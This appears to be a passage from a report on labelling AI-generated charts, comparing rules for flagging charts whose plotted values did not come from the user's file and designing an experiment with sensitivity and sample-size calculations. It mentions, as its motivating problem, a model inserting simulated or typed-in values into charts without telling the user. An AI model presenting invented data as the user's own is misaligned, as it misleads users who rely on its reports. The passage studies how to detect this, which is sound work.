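Software could easily mark each chart whose program calls a random number generator, but most of the marks would be wrong because many such programs use randomness for legitimate reasons. The following counts, invented for illustration, compare this rule with a narrower one that marks a chart only if some plotted values did not come from the file and the user did not ask for projections. Out of 1,000 charts, 50 contain simulated data, 40 of them from a random generator and 10 typed in by the model. Another 100 are forecasts that the user requested and that use random numbers. Of the remaining 850, 150 use randomness for other legitimate reasons.

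| | Mark any randomness | Mark unrequested values from outside the file |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated charts marked | 40 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Requested forecasts marked | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other genuine charts marked | 150 of 850 | 5 of 850 |
| Total marks | 290 | 63 |
| Marks that are correct | 14% | 76% |

Under the first rule, a user would see about six false marks for every useful one. If the manager made 20 charts a month, she would see a mark more than once a week, but a useful one less than once a month. Suppose, as a crude model, that users heed marks at the same rate that past marks have been correct. They would then heed about 6 of the 40 correct marks under the first rule and about 37 of the 48 under the second. The first rule catches nearly as many simulated charts as the second, but in this model most of the benefit is lost because users have learned that its marks are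 usually wrong.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes a persistent warning in the chat interface that encourages users to verify the model's answers. The warning is easy to add, but because it never changes, users can't learn anything from it about a particular answer.

This is in some tension with the lesson from the "TRUE" stamps, which was to label every chart. A tool can do both if the line under an ordinary chart is small and plain, and only exceptions get bold type, stripes or a question. The manager may well stop reading "36 of 36", which is harmless as long as "Clinic C: 12 random values, not from your file" looks different. It is hard to tell from the label experiments whether she would still notice the exception after three months. Höltervennhoff and colleagues, whose survey took participants a median of ten minutes, ask for research on repeated exposure.

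### An experiment with simulated charts

Most of the uncertainty comes from having to apply findings about headlines and meals to charts. To test charts directly, researchers would recruit people who use spreadsheets at work but cannot read code, and give each of them a file like waits.csv and a role like the manager's. Each person would make six requests and receive a chart for each. Five charts would be genuine, including one requested forecast. The other would secretly be simulated, with believable values, and would appear among the last three so that people have time to settle into a routine first.

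Chance would assign each person to one of four versions of the tool:

- The code stays collapsed behind a link, as in ordinary ChatGPT.
- The code is open above the chart.
- A source line under the chart gives the number of values from the file.
- The tool withholds a chart with unrequested invented values and asks whether to show it anyway.

For each chart, participants would choose whether to use it in a report or send it back, and give a reason. The researchers should not ask whether the chart is fake, because the question would make people more alert than they are in ordinary use. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards.

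The results need two scores per group. One is detection, the share of people who send the simulated chart back because its data did not come from the file. The other is false rejection, the share of genuine charts that people send back. Detection alone would reward a design that made everyone suspicious. Höltervennhoff and colleagues combined two such rates into a measure called sensitivity, which for this experiment would be

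*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false rejection rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Suppose open code led people to reject 40 per cent of simulated charts and 35 per cent of genuine ones, while the source line led them to reject 40 and 5 per cent. The detection rates are identical, but *d′* is 0.13 for the open code and 1.39 for the source line.

The groups could be small if the designs differ a lot. Suppose 10 per cent of people detect the simulated chart with collapsed code (*p*₁) and 40 per cent with a source line (*p*₂), which are both guesses, and let *p̄* be their average, 25 per cent. The usual formula for the number of people per group is

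*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. The bracket is 1.96 × 0.612 + 0.84 × 0.574, or about 1.68. Squaring it gives 2.83, and dividing that by 0.3² gives about 31.5, so each group needs 32 people. The researchers would expect about 3 people to detect the simulated chart in one group and 13 in the other.

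Four groups of 32 would require at least 128 people. Using a stricter threshold to account for the six possible comparisons between groups raises the number to 49 per group. Distinguishing 20 per cent from 30 per cent would take 294 per group. False rejections are harder to measure because they are rarer. Showing that a label raises them from 5 to 10 per cent would take about 435 judgements per group, or 87 people judging five genuine charts each, and somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to be similar.

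Paid participants in a half-hour study probably read labels more carefully than a busy manager would, so a label that failed here would be unlikely to work in a product. Chat companies are better placed to study habit, because they could show the source line to a random selection of users for several months and count how often people upload their file again after seeing "0 of 36".
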